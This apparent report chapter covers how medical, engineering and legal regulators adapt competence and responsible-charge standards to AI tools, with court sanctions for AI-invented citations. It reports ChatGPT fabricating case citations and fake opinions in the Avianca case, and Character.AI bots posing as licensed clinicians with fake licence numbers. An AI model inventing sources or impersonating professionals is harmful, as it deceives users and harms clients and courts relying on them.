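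Doctronic's 250 reviewed renewals in each class of drugs resemble the supervised cases that New York's health department asked of keyhole surgeons in 1992. Surgeons learn from supervised operations, but the software does not improve as it handles more renewals unless the company changes it. The reviewed renewals therefore serve only as a test, and their number limits what the test can show.

A system that makes a serious error in 1.2% of cases still has about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 250 cases without one. Finding no serious errors in the first 250 renewals in a class therefore rules out only error rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 100 cases would rule out only rates above roughly 3%. Both calculations assume that the reviewing doctor catches every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

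Random sampling is less likely to catch rare mistakes than common ones. Suppose Doctronic's system renews 10,000 prescriptions by itself and makes ten dangerous errors. If reviewers check a random 10%, they have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the errors. That may be tolerable for a mild skin cream, but for drugs with dangerous interactions, a regulator would want another way of finding harm, such as reports from pharmacists and hospitals.

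### Why FSMB started again

The Federation of State Medical Boards announced its AI workgroup on 19 May 2026. The federation's 2024 policy assumes that a licensed doctor decides whether to accept the software's advice. Its description of a failure to apply human judgement therefore doesn't cover a program that renews a prescription without a doctor seeing it. According to Sherman, a board has authority over the licence holder, but whether it has authority over the tool depends on the statute.

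FSMB cited the spread of sandboxes as a reason for the new work. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted them for healthcare AI and seven more states had bills pending, according to Sherman. FSMB asked the group to examine services sold directly to patients as well as tools inside hospital record systems, and to consider what qualifications and oversight duties the responsible practitioners should have. In July, Public Citizen (2026) published a letter from 11 organisations urging FSMB to push state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until further review of their legality and safety.

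In December 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) recommended doctor-level standards for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 8 December 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Landi noted that the recommendations could have major implications for the companies behind these tools if state boards adopted them. The workgroup's report is due to go to FSMB's delegates in April 2027.

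A doctor's standard is hard to apply to software. A medical licence lets its holder do almost anything in medicine, on the theory that a doctor knows when to stop and refer the patient. A program that renews prescriptions lacks a doctor's general training. In slides on a proposed AI work group, the State of Utah mentions a licensing model with a defined scope, proof of competency and supervised deployment, which is closer to hospital privileging than to a full licence. The work group would review the evidence on each tool and make recommendations to the Medical Board, giving Utah's doctors the role they lacked in January.

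### No known discipline over AI

As of early December 2026, no state medical board is publicly known to have disciplined a doctor for misusing AI. Sherman's August survey of board activity included committees, pilot programs and software purchases, but no such case. In law, by contrast, Colorado's disciplinary judge ruled on AI-invented citations within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

Doctors may well be misusing AI without boards noticing. A judge can discover a fabricated citation by looking it up, and the false reference is in a public file. But an error in an AI-drafted medical note stays in a private record, and a board usually learns of it only if someone complains. Even then, the board might discipline the doctor for inadequate records without mentioning the software. Sherman asked regulators whether their process would recognise an AI-related complaint if one arrived the next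 day.

The clearest public enforcement has targeted a company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Pennsylvania sued it in May 2026 to stop the bots from posing as licensed clinicians. In the state's tests, bots had supplied fake Pennsylvania licence numbers on request. Because the bots had no licence, the state could sue without deciding how well a doctor must understand AI.

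## How does engineering apply an old duty to new computing tools?

Engineering boards, like medical boards, can discipline people but not software. Their central rule works fairly well within that limit. An engineer may seal a design only if she was in responsible charge of it, meaning that she directly controlled and personally supervised the work, and she is responsible for it whatever tools she used. Engineers' ethics bodies applied this duty to computer drafting in 1990, and they and some licensing boards applied it to AI in 2025. North Carolina's detailed version of the rule doesn't mention computer drafting or AI.

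### What counts as control

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023) date from 1976 and took their present form on 1 May 2024. They require an engineer who delegates tasks to have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work" and to meet four conditions. The table applies these to the engineer in Raleigh who let a program choose the steel for a footbridge.

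| Requirement | What it means for the footbridge |
|---|---|
| Authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, in progress and when finished | She can overrule the program's choice of steel while the design is still open, not only at the end |
| Personal awareness of the scope, needs, limits and special requirements | She knows, for instance, that a maintenance truck will cross the bridge and that the river floods |
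| Ability to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency | She can explain why these beams are deep enough, and "the program picked them" is not an answer |
| Full responsibility for the work | She keeps the calculations and drawings that prove she was in charge |

The engineer has the burden of proving that she supervised the work. If the board asks how she did so and her project file is empty, the missing records count against her. The lawyers' duty to keep up with technology carries no equivalent burden of proof.

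Everything in the table applies whichever tool the engineer used. Whether it was a spreadsheet, a structural analysis package or a chatbot, the engineer would still have to explain the beams. Unlike the Massachusetts requirement on electronic records for doctors, North Carolina's engineering rule does not refer to any product or programme that could go out of date.

But a rule on responsible charge can still be too narrow, as North Carolina's used to be. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that until May 2024 an engineer could be in responsible charge only of her own employees. The old text also listed what supervision involved, including all contacts with the client, financial control and staff training. This tied the duty to one way of running an office. An engineer who closely supervised an outside contractor's drawings could not seal them,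 while one who hired staff and barely looked at their work might have seemed to comply. After years of discussion, the board dropped the word "employee". Tripp, the board's lawyer, does not mention AI, but the change also suits AI tools, because a program that does a junior engineer's work is not an employee.

Tripp also reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge that Stacey Smith, a former board member, wrote for the board's newsletter in 2016. Most of the questions work for software, such as whether the engineer set the parameters, can require changes, and was involved from start to finish. Others fit badly because they assume a human assistant. An engineer who buys an AI program did not train it. She may learn how well it performs, but one of Smith's questions is whether she is familiar with the assistant's methods, and nobody fully understands the methods of a large AI model.

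### Two early opinions on design software

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has published ethics opinions since 1958. Its Board of Ethical Review had decided nearly 650 cases by 2021, each based on a short scenario, according to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021). The opinions interpret the society's own code, so licensing boards do not have to follow them.

In Case 90-6, the ethics board decided that an engineer could properly seal drawings made with computer-assisted drafting and design software, whether she made them herself or other engineers made them under her direction and control. The board treated earlier drafting programs as a mere improvement on manual drafting. It was more worried about software that also helped with the design, because an engineer needed training to use it and had to know its limits. Otherwise she might lean on it as a "crutch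 or substitute for judgement". The board also predicted that AI would come soon.

In Case 98-3, an engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised designing any construction project was "as easy as pointing and clicking your mouse", even a highway for someone who had never designed one. The engineer ordered the disc and began offering facility design and construction services, with no experience of such work or of the software. The ethics board found this unethical but said it was not rejecting computers.

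The cases differ in whether the engineer could have judged a design without the program. In Case 90-6, the software saved time for people who were already competent. In Case 98-3, it was the only source of competence for the engineer, who had no way to notice a bad answer.

### The engineer who lost a mentor

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, applies the same reasoning to AI. The newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced it in September 2025.

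Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has to write a report for a client on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site. The client also needs plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A is technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs. The drafting software is new to the market, and the engineer has never used it before.

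Engineer A enters the client's information into an open-source AI program to draft the report. The engineer then checks the draft's key facts against journal articles, searches the web for copied wording, and seals the report as a draft. Engineer A gives the design documents only a cursory review, makes some adjustments for the site, and does not mention AI in either document. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

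The ethics board answered three questions.

Engineer A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and checked the text thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's draft, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A entered the client's private information into the program without the client's permission and did not cite the technical sources behind the text.

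Using AI for the design documents was ethically acceptable, but Engineer A misused it by failing to maintain responsible charge. The ethics board held that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". An engineer should set the program's guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations and accept a design only once she understands it. The board described Engineer A as working in a compromised way, without the colleague who used to catch mistakes, but did not call Engineer A incompetent.

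Engineer A did not have to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, just as engineers need not disclose other design software. The ethics board still advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The ethics board's reasoning on confidentiality is shaky in one respect. It treated uploading data to an open-source interface as equivalent to putting it in the public domain, but confidentiality depends on where the data goes and who can read it. Open-source means that anyone may read and reuse the software's code. An engineer can run such software on her own computer without revealing anything, while a closed commercial chatbot may keep what she types.

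Under NSPE's code, engineers "shall give credit" for engineering work to those who deserve it. The ethics board wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped both documents so much that this provision warranted disclosure, yet it concluded that there was no obligation to disclose. An engineer looking for a firm rule will probably rely on the conclusion. Rhode Island's advisory guidelines call for more disclosure from lawyers.

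The hardest problem is the timing of the engineer's review. Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which the ethics board quoted, reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing them. Yet Engineer A controlled the report by supplying information, refining a few prompts and checking what came back. If that was enough for a report, it is unclear why a similar process with much better checking would not be enough for a design. Suppose an engineer has AI produce a drainage plan from her specifications and then spends two weeks recalculating every pipe. The ethics board faulted Engineer A for checking too little, which suggests that this engineer would meet the standard. Under the definition, she might not, unless writing the specifications counts as taking part in the design.

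### North Carolina asks for work that engineers can reproduce

North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors, which can revoke licences, approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on 16 July 2025. Most of the three pages restate the responsible charge rule as it applies to AI. An engineer must be directly involved during the work as well as at the end, and must not use AI to take on projects outside her competence.

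The rule's four requirements apply when an engineer delegates tasks "to others", which might not include software. The guidelines also resolve this ambiguity by requiring an engineer who uses AI to stay in responsible charge of all aspects of the work, whether AI merely helps or produces the final product.

Three of the demands are more specific than anything in Case 24-2:

- The engineer may enter only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete.
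- She should keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, her assessment of the tool and how she validated the results.
- She must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

Engineers can meet the demand about data because it covers what they put into a program. New Mexico's first AI policy for doctors, by contrast, covered what the developer trained the program on.

Reproducing the output is more difficult. Suppose a program compares 40,000 combinations of beam sizes for a roof and picks the lightest safe one. An engineer could not repeat that search by hand, but she could check in an afternoon that the chosen beams will hold. Reading "reproduce" as deriving for herself that the design works fits the rule better than reading it as repeating the search, since the rule only requires her to answer questions about her decisions. The literal reading would prevent her from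 using the program at all, and it would make little sense for generative AI, which often gives different answers to the same request.

The rule does not require work to be reproducible, and engineers routinely rely on ordinary analysis software whose calculations would take a lifetime by hand. An engineer who could explain and defend an AI-assisted design but not recreate it would go against the guidelines, but the board would still have to show that she breached the rule, and she might well win. The record-keeping demand has a stronger basis in the rule, which already puts the burden of proof on her and expects her to keep the documents.

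The outcome for Engineer A's design documents would have been much the same in North Carolina, because a cursory review would not satisfy the rule or the guidelines. The report would probably pass the reproducibility test, since the engineer could have written it without AI, though less elegantly. The guidelines don't address disclosure. The board can see the engineer's records if it investigates, but a client has no similar way to learn that the engineer used AI.

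### A national statement for the boards to use

NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, adopted its position statement on AI at its August 2025 meeting. According to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025), the statement is meant to address ethical concerns and ensure responsible use as AI develops. Under the statement, engineers must not use AI to practise beyond their competence and must independently check its output before relying on it. The statement uses weaker language about knowledge, saying that engineers "should stay informed" about what AI can and cannot do in their field. NCEES also urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules.

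The statement binds nobody, despite the word "must". The NCEES bylaws, reprinted in its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025), bar the council's directors from interfering with a state board's regulation of its licensees. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, for example, sent the statement to every licensee "for your awareness and consideration" in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and warned clearly that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board cited a noticeable national increase in plans and analyses generated with AI, and said that more guidance or regulation might follow.

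Other bodies have mostly offered encouragement and advice. In the newsletter column *Artificial intelligence and the engineer*, Ramsey, the 2025 chair of Florida's licensing board, described AI as a powerful tool that would not replace engineers' expertise in the near term. Georgia PELS Board's *2025 NCEES Annual Meeting Recap* reports that delegates discussed AI in engineering deliverables and that a committee would keep monitoring it. NCSEA, a national council of structural engineers' associations, says its resources include sample AI policies and frameworks for evaluating tools. PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, reports in *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI* that the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in July 2024 under which AI can assist engineers but not replace their judgement.

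| Date | Document | Legal force | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | American Society of Civil Engineers' policy | Society statement | 20 |
| 16 July 2025 | North Carolina's guidelines | Board guidance on a binding rule | 32 |
| August 2025 | NCEES's position statement | Advice to boards and engineers | 33 |
| September 2025 | NSPE's Case 24-2 announced | Interpretation of a society's code | 34 |
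| 23 January 2026 | Idaho's letter | Information for licensees | 38 |

Engineering's regulators took nearly twice as long to respond as the medical boards' federation and more than twice as long as California's bar. This may be partly because chatbots were useful to lawyers, who work mainly with text, before they were much use for designing bridges. The date from which to measure the delay is therefore less certain for engineering than for law.

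The delay also mattered less because engineers already had a usable duty. An engineer who sealed an unchecked AI design in 2023 was breaking North Carolina's rule, which then required direct supervisory control. But she lacked advice on how to check such a design and what records to keep.

Firms seem to have needed that advice. The ACEC Research Institute is the research arm of a trade association for engineering companies. Its report *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) drew on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. It found that many firms were adopting AI without comprehensive rules of their own, often through individual employees' experiments. People in every group said that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The sample was small and chosen for its range of views, so the study cannot show how common either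 the practice or the opinion is. But insurers and regulators have different reasons for wanting somebody to be responsible, so their agreement carries some weight.

### Structural failures get into the model text first

NCEES has been more willing to consider new wording about failing structures than about AI. Its member boards received 96 motions for the August 2026 meeting, and none concerned AI. A task force responded to recent failures with a motion on assessing existing structures, and rated four activities by how much engineering judgement they need. It rated commissioning systems and overseeing construction low, routine inspection medium, and assessing a structure's condition high, with a high to severe risk to the public if done badly.

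NCEES acknowledges that most states already counted the evaluation of structures as engineering. The motion would state this explicitly in the model law, much as the American Bar Association did with technology in 2012. A failure gave the task force a reason to close a gap between states that careful readers could have closed by interpretation. The 2025 AI statement cites only general ethical and safety concerns, not a failure, and it led to a text that no legislature has to consider.

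The boards have also been reluctant to speed up the process. In 2025 Oklahoma's board proposed changing how the council approves amendments to its model texts, and the other boards voted the proposal down. A motion for the 2026 meeting would let NCEES's directors adopt an amendment once the boards had approved it and the drafting committee had refined the wording, avoiding a second vote a year later. The directors did not endorse the motion.

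### When the seal itself is false

Responsible charge works only if a seal reliably identifies the person who was in charge. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a set of training slides from North Carolina's licensing board, describes a national rise in forged seals. Some freelancers use false profiles to win projects that members of the public post on freelancing websites, then deliver drawings with fraudulent credentials, often including a real engineer's licence number. The platform may remove the profile, but the forger can create another.

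Many of these freelancers are overseas, where a state board has little power, and North Carolina's board has asked the state's attorney general for help. Evans notes that people have also used AI to create fraudulent documents. He asks whether engineers will eventually have to certify their work only through authenticated electronic systems. A starting point is NCEES's model rules, which describe a digital signature that only its owner controls and that becomes invalid if anyone alters the document. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals.

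Forgery is a different problem from Engineer A's, because a better competence standard would not stop a forger, who has no licence to lose. In the 2025 financial year, 35% of the North Carolina board's 164 cases already involved people without a licence.

### Should people who build AI need a licence?

Responsible charge puts all the responsibility on the engineer who uses a program and none on whoever made it. NSPE has tried to change this. In August 2021, it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support the involvement of licensed engineers or certified individuals in developing AI. In September 2023, it took the position that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure (NSPE, 2023). A later version adds people who deploy such systems and refers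 to "licensing AI engineers". Neither version has legal force, and a state would have to change its statute to require the licences.

NSPE mainly argues that a licence ensures qualifications, experience and accountability. It also wants software upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original launch, which is sensible for products that change every few months.

A stronger argument for licensing is a duty that licensed engineers already have. In North Carolina, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers the public must tell her employer, the client and any appropriate regulator about the possible consequences. An unlicensed developer who thinks a water plant's control system is unsafe has no such duty under the engineering rules, and a manager can tell him to drop it. A licensed developer could lose her licence for staying quiet, which gives her a reason to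 speak up and a justification to give an employer who objects.

Current law may also cover more than it seems to. The model definition of engineering practice includes the design of machines, processes and systems that could affect public safety, if the work requires engineering education and experience. On a broad reading, designing some AI for power grids or water treatment is already engineering practice, and NSPE is asking states to apply an existing rule.

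The first objection is that NSPE's test, a "direct impact on public safety", is hard to apply to a general chatbot, though it is easy to apply to software that runs a dam. The people who train a chatbot cannot know whether someone will use it to plan a holiday or to size a beam. If the test covers their work, it covers almost all AI development. If it doesn't, engineers can still use chatbots from unlicensed developers on work that affects public safety.

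Responsible charge also fits poorly with how developers build large AI models. An engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions in her design. A developer can explain how a model was trained and tested, but usually not why the model left out a particular safety feature. A developer could not honestly seal such a system unless boards changed what they mean by responsible charge.

A licence for a new discipline would probably need its own examination. NCEES's policies require an accredited degree programme in the field, a national professional or technical society willing to support the examination, and requests from at least ten state boards that can show a need. NCEES reviews whether to keep an examination if too few people take it. Many AI developers work for companies that do not need a sealed drawing to sell their product, so few would have a reason to take the examination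 unless the law required them to. A state licence would also not cover developers abroad, whose models anyone can download.

NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and influence if AI companies had to employ them. That doesn't make its position wrong, but it is a reason to look for a narrower version. The most workable one is probably to require a license for the person who puts AI into a particular safety-critical system, such as the engineer who approves its use in a water plant's controls. She knows the site, can set limits on what the software may do, and can test it against those limits before and after each upgrade. She could meet the four requirements of responsible charge without having to explain how the model works internally.

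## When can an updated standard be enforced?

Regulators can enforce a competence standard only when four conditions hold. The duty must be specific enough for people to agree when a practitioner has broken it. Someone must be able to see the breach. That person must have standing to complain and a reason to do so. A body with legal power and enough staff must then act on the complaint.

A fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist, usually meets all four conditions. Colorado suspended a lawyer over fabricated citations less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ABA's 2012 duty to keep up with technology is harder to enforce, because it is worded so loosely that lawyers can disagree about what breaches it, and most of the likely breaches go unseen.

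### A lawyer who could not file his forms

James Oliver had practised law in Oklahoma since 1967, and in the bankruptcy courts for nearly thirty years, when a federal bankruptcy judge twice suspended him from her court because he kept making mistakes in his electronic forms. The first suspension, in October 2014, was for at least 30 days, and the second, the following January, was for at least 60. She then assigned him nine documents as "homework" and told him that even typing errors would count. In June 2015 she barred him from her court permanently.

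The bankruptcy court's order led to a case before the Supreme Court of Oklahoma, because lawyers who lose the right to practise in one place can face discipline in another. In *State ex rel. Oklahoma Bar Association v. Oliver* (2016), the majority publicly censured Oliver for failing to report his suspensions to the state bar and for telling his clients about them late, and ordered him to pay $1,317.47 in costs. They held that weak computer skills did not by themselves disqualify him from practising in Oklahoma's courts, and the bar's lawyers had not argued otherwise. The majority advised him to improve his skills or, better, to hire a capable assistant.

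Two dissenting justices would have suspended Oliver for two years and a day. They thought the majority had mistaken unwillingness for computer illiteracy, since he had ignored the bankruptcy court's local rules and insulted the staff who tried to help him.

The Law for Lawyers Today's *Don't they have e-filing where you come from* (2016), a blog post on the case, summed up the result as "No tech knowledge? No problem in OK." That fairly describes the state court's decision, but the bankruptcy judge had enforced a technology standard quite effectively. She could do so because her court's rules specified how to complete a form, she saw every faulty form, and she could bar Oliver from her court herself.

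Oklahoma adopted the ABA's comment on technology six months after the decision, so the comment played no part in the case. It would probably have made little difference, because a disciplinary prosecutor has to charge a lawyer with breaking a rule, and the comment can at most help to show what the competence rule requires. No reported sanction appears to rest on the comment alone. The Kansas lawyer suspended in 2008 for filing on paper had broken a court's filing requirement, which is a much clearer breach than failing to "keep abreast" of technology.

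Rosenof's complaint that the comment gives no way to tell when a lawyer has fallen short is essentially about enforcement. A lawyer who has never heard of multifactor authentication arguably breaches the duty every working day, but her clients can't tell and her opponents don't care. If a thief eventually gets into her email, a client may complain. The bar would then most likely charge her under the rule on protecting confidential information, which uses the mandatory "shall".

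### Why courts caught the invented cases first

In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI errors, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when the airline and the judge questioned them. They also produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

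Castel did not need a new rule about AI, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a lawyer who signed a filing already certified that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments had support in existing law or made a serious case for changing it. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that Castel told the *Mata* lawyers that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

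The breach is also easy to detect, because anyone can look up a citation. Hicks describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that finds a case from its citation. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Opponents have good reason to check, since exposing a false authority may win the argument. *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, a guide from the law firm RumbergerKirk, reports that a Florida appeals court has told lawyers to point out such errors in the other side's filings.

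Subtler mistakes are harder to catch. If a brief cites a real case for a point it does not support, someone has to read the case to find the error. Checking whether a later court has overturned the case requires a citator, a service that tracks what has happened to each decision since, and the established ones charge for access. Hicks also cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Opponents will not complain about a needless concession, because they benefit from it.

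Outside court, there may be no opponent to check a lawyer's work. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a lease for a tenant, and the draft omits the clause that would let the tenant leave early. The landlord's lawyer has no duty to mention the omission, so the tenant may not find out for years, if ever.

### From a fine to a suspended licence

A fine like Castel's does not affect a lawyer's licence. Discipline requires a separate case before a licensing authority, and Colorado soon brought one against Zachariah Crabill, who had filed a motion with citations from ChatGPT. By the hearing he knew something was wrong with the citations, but he did not say so and falsely blamed an intern. On 22 November 2023, the state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Crabill had to serve 90 days, with two years' probation in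 place of the rest.

*People v. Crabill* applied ordinary rules, including those on competence and honesty. The discipline came just under 12 months after ChatGPT's release and eight months after the Avianca brief. California's State Bar published its first guidance on generative AI in the same month, so discipline for misusing the technology came about as early as advice on using it.

A California case from 2025 and 2026 shows each step by which a lawyer's error reached the licensing authority. The dates come from the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition*, an agreement between the bar and the lawyer, Sepideh Ardestani.

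- 26 March 2025: Ardestani asks a federal court to reconsider sending her client's wage claim to arbitration. Many of her citations and quotations are false or do not support her points.
- 9 April: The employers' lawyers point this out in their response.
- 18 April: Ardestani calls the errors minor and typographical.
- 13 June: The judge questions her in court, and she suggests that she mixed up her handwritten notes.
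- 9 September: The court fines her $1,500.
- By mid-April 2026: She agrees with the State Bar to a 30-day suspension, a year's probation, a fresh pass in the ethics examination and ten hours of courses on technology, at least five of them on AI.

Ardestani breached the ordinary rule on competence by signing the motion without checking its citations, so the State Bar did not have to prove that she had used AI. The agreement records that it was still unclear how the false citations got into the motion. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles lawyer who agreed to discipline that February over misquoted case law had also failed "to perform legal services with competence".

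Ardestani was probably not suspended for the competence breach, though. Under California's standards for sanctions, a limited failure of competence can end in only a reproval. The State Bar applied the harsher standard for misrepresentation to a court, under which actual suspension or disbarment is the presumed sanction even if the misrepresentation was made through gross negligence.

The bar must also learn of an error before it can enforce a standard. California lawyers must report court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, a duty discussed in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026), and the court must notify the bar as well. In 2026, a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer representing the insurer State Farm who had filed several motions with nonexistent cases and invented quotations. The fine was $999.99, one cent below the threshold, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney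 Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A judge may have good reasons not to put a lawyer's licence at risk, but when a fine falls below the threshold, the bar depends on someone else to complain.

Other judges have made sure that the licensing authority learns of the misconduct. A Florida appeals court counted at least 46 errors in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In Ohio, a federal judge fined Arleesha Wilson $7,500 for citing four nonexistent cases in a brief and ordered her to send the ruling to the Cleveland bar association. When asked for copies of the four cases, Wilson had sent 1,395 pages of other decisions, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026, about a year and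 a half after the brief (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).

A sanction can also spread from one court to another without a full retrial of the facts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the immigration lawyer Mike Singh Sethi for six months in June 2026. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) extended the suspension to the immigration courts, with the same start date. Sethi had argued that requiring him to disclose or verify his citations would be enough to protect the public.

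| Case | Who acted | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Federal trial judge, New York | $5,000, and letters to the client and the judges |
| *People v. Crabill*, November 2023 | Colorado's disciplinary judge | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | Federal trial court, Oregon | $110,204.38 in total, the largest US figure involving a lawyer as of October 2026 |
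| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | Federal appeals court (Fifth Circuit) | $2,500 |
| Ardestani, 2026 | California State Bar Court | 30-day suspension, probation and courses |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Sethi's case), June 2026 | Federal appeals court (Ninth Circuit) | $2,500 for each of two lawyers, and six months' suspension from that court |
| Wilson, November 2026 | Supreme Court of Ohio | Indefinite suspension, partly for unrelated misconduct |

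Dishonesty explains much of the range of sanctions. In *Fletcher*, the judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche*, the judges warned lawyers to read everything they cite and to disclose AI errors "quickly and transparently". Other cases also involved unrelated misconduct. Wilson had neglected clients, and *LA eviction lawyer Dennis Block faces probation over AI misuse, client charges* (Rynning, 2026) reports that Block had admitted charging improper fees. These sanctions are therefore poor evidence of what a lawyer would get for incompetence with AI alone.

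Enforcement also takes staff. The judge in Ardestani's case had to review her citations independently, in a district with one of the country's heaviest caseloads. California's Court of Appeal appointed a judge just to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases from one county prosecutor's office (Khari Johnson, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, 2026). The State Bar cannot easily move such cases to a quicker process. One of its judges refused to send a lawyer with AI citations to the bar's alternative discipline programme and doubted there could be any grounds for it (Law360, *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*). In April 2026 the bar announced charges against two lawyers and an agreement with a third, a small number for a state of California's size (Daily Journal, *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations*, 2026).

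### What the count of cases measures

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often AI errors reached courts. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

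The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes false citations unrelated to AI and, with some exceptions, unproved allegations. An entry need not involve a sanction or a lawyer. Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, when the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

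Of those 587 cases, 116 were flagged for a professional sanction, which does not necessarily mean that a licensing authority acted. Only 158 had a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and these amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees. In most cases that a court notices, the lawyer therefore suffers some embarrassment and perhaps pays a few thousand dollars.

The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the rise must be because Charlotin began searching only in 2025. The worldwide quarterly count has since begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace that would give about 200 in all. Late discoveries will probably raise the most recent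 figures.

Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline and told Robert that "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". His view is reasonable for invented cases, given how many documents courts receive. But the database includes only errors that a judge noticed, so its count is a poor measure of misread cases and weak arguments. If models stop inventing citations but keep making subtler mistakes, the count will fall faster than the harm to clients.

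### What a signature certifies

Courts also began writing rules aimed at AI, starting with individual judges. In May 2023, before Castel ruled, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. A standing order like this, which applies to all of a judge's cases, takes effect quickly because it needs no committee, but it binds only people who appear before that judge. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole court and declined to adopt one.

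In Florida, many courts have written their own rules on generative AI. In January 2026, the trial court for the Miami area ordered anyone using it in a filing to disclose it there and certify that they had independently verified all facts and citations (Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*). Other circuits issued their own orders. Meanwhile, appeals judges had asked the committees that draft court rules to consider a standard certificate for the whole state, according to The Florida Bar.

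On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* changed what a signature on a court filing means. From 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges may punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond. The rule also covers people without lawyers, who produce most of the known errors. A companion order, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), barred lower courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements.

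Under the rule's wording, lawyers who sign a filing represent that its citations are correct, whether or not they checked them, although the State Bar of Wisconsin's article on the rule treats the signature as a statement that the lawyer has verified the authorities. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses one bad citation has therefore made a false representation. Signers vouch that a filing has good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the clause on citations has no such qualification. This makes a breach easy to prove, but it also means that some honest mistakes count as breaches. Judges can forgive these because sanctions are optional.

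It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that does not support the lawyer's point. *A positive step* (2026), a blog post on the Florida decision, treats such miscitation as a broader problem that long predates AI. If courts read the phrase as covering only names, dates and page numbers, this more common error would fall under the older, vaguer duty to have good grounds.

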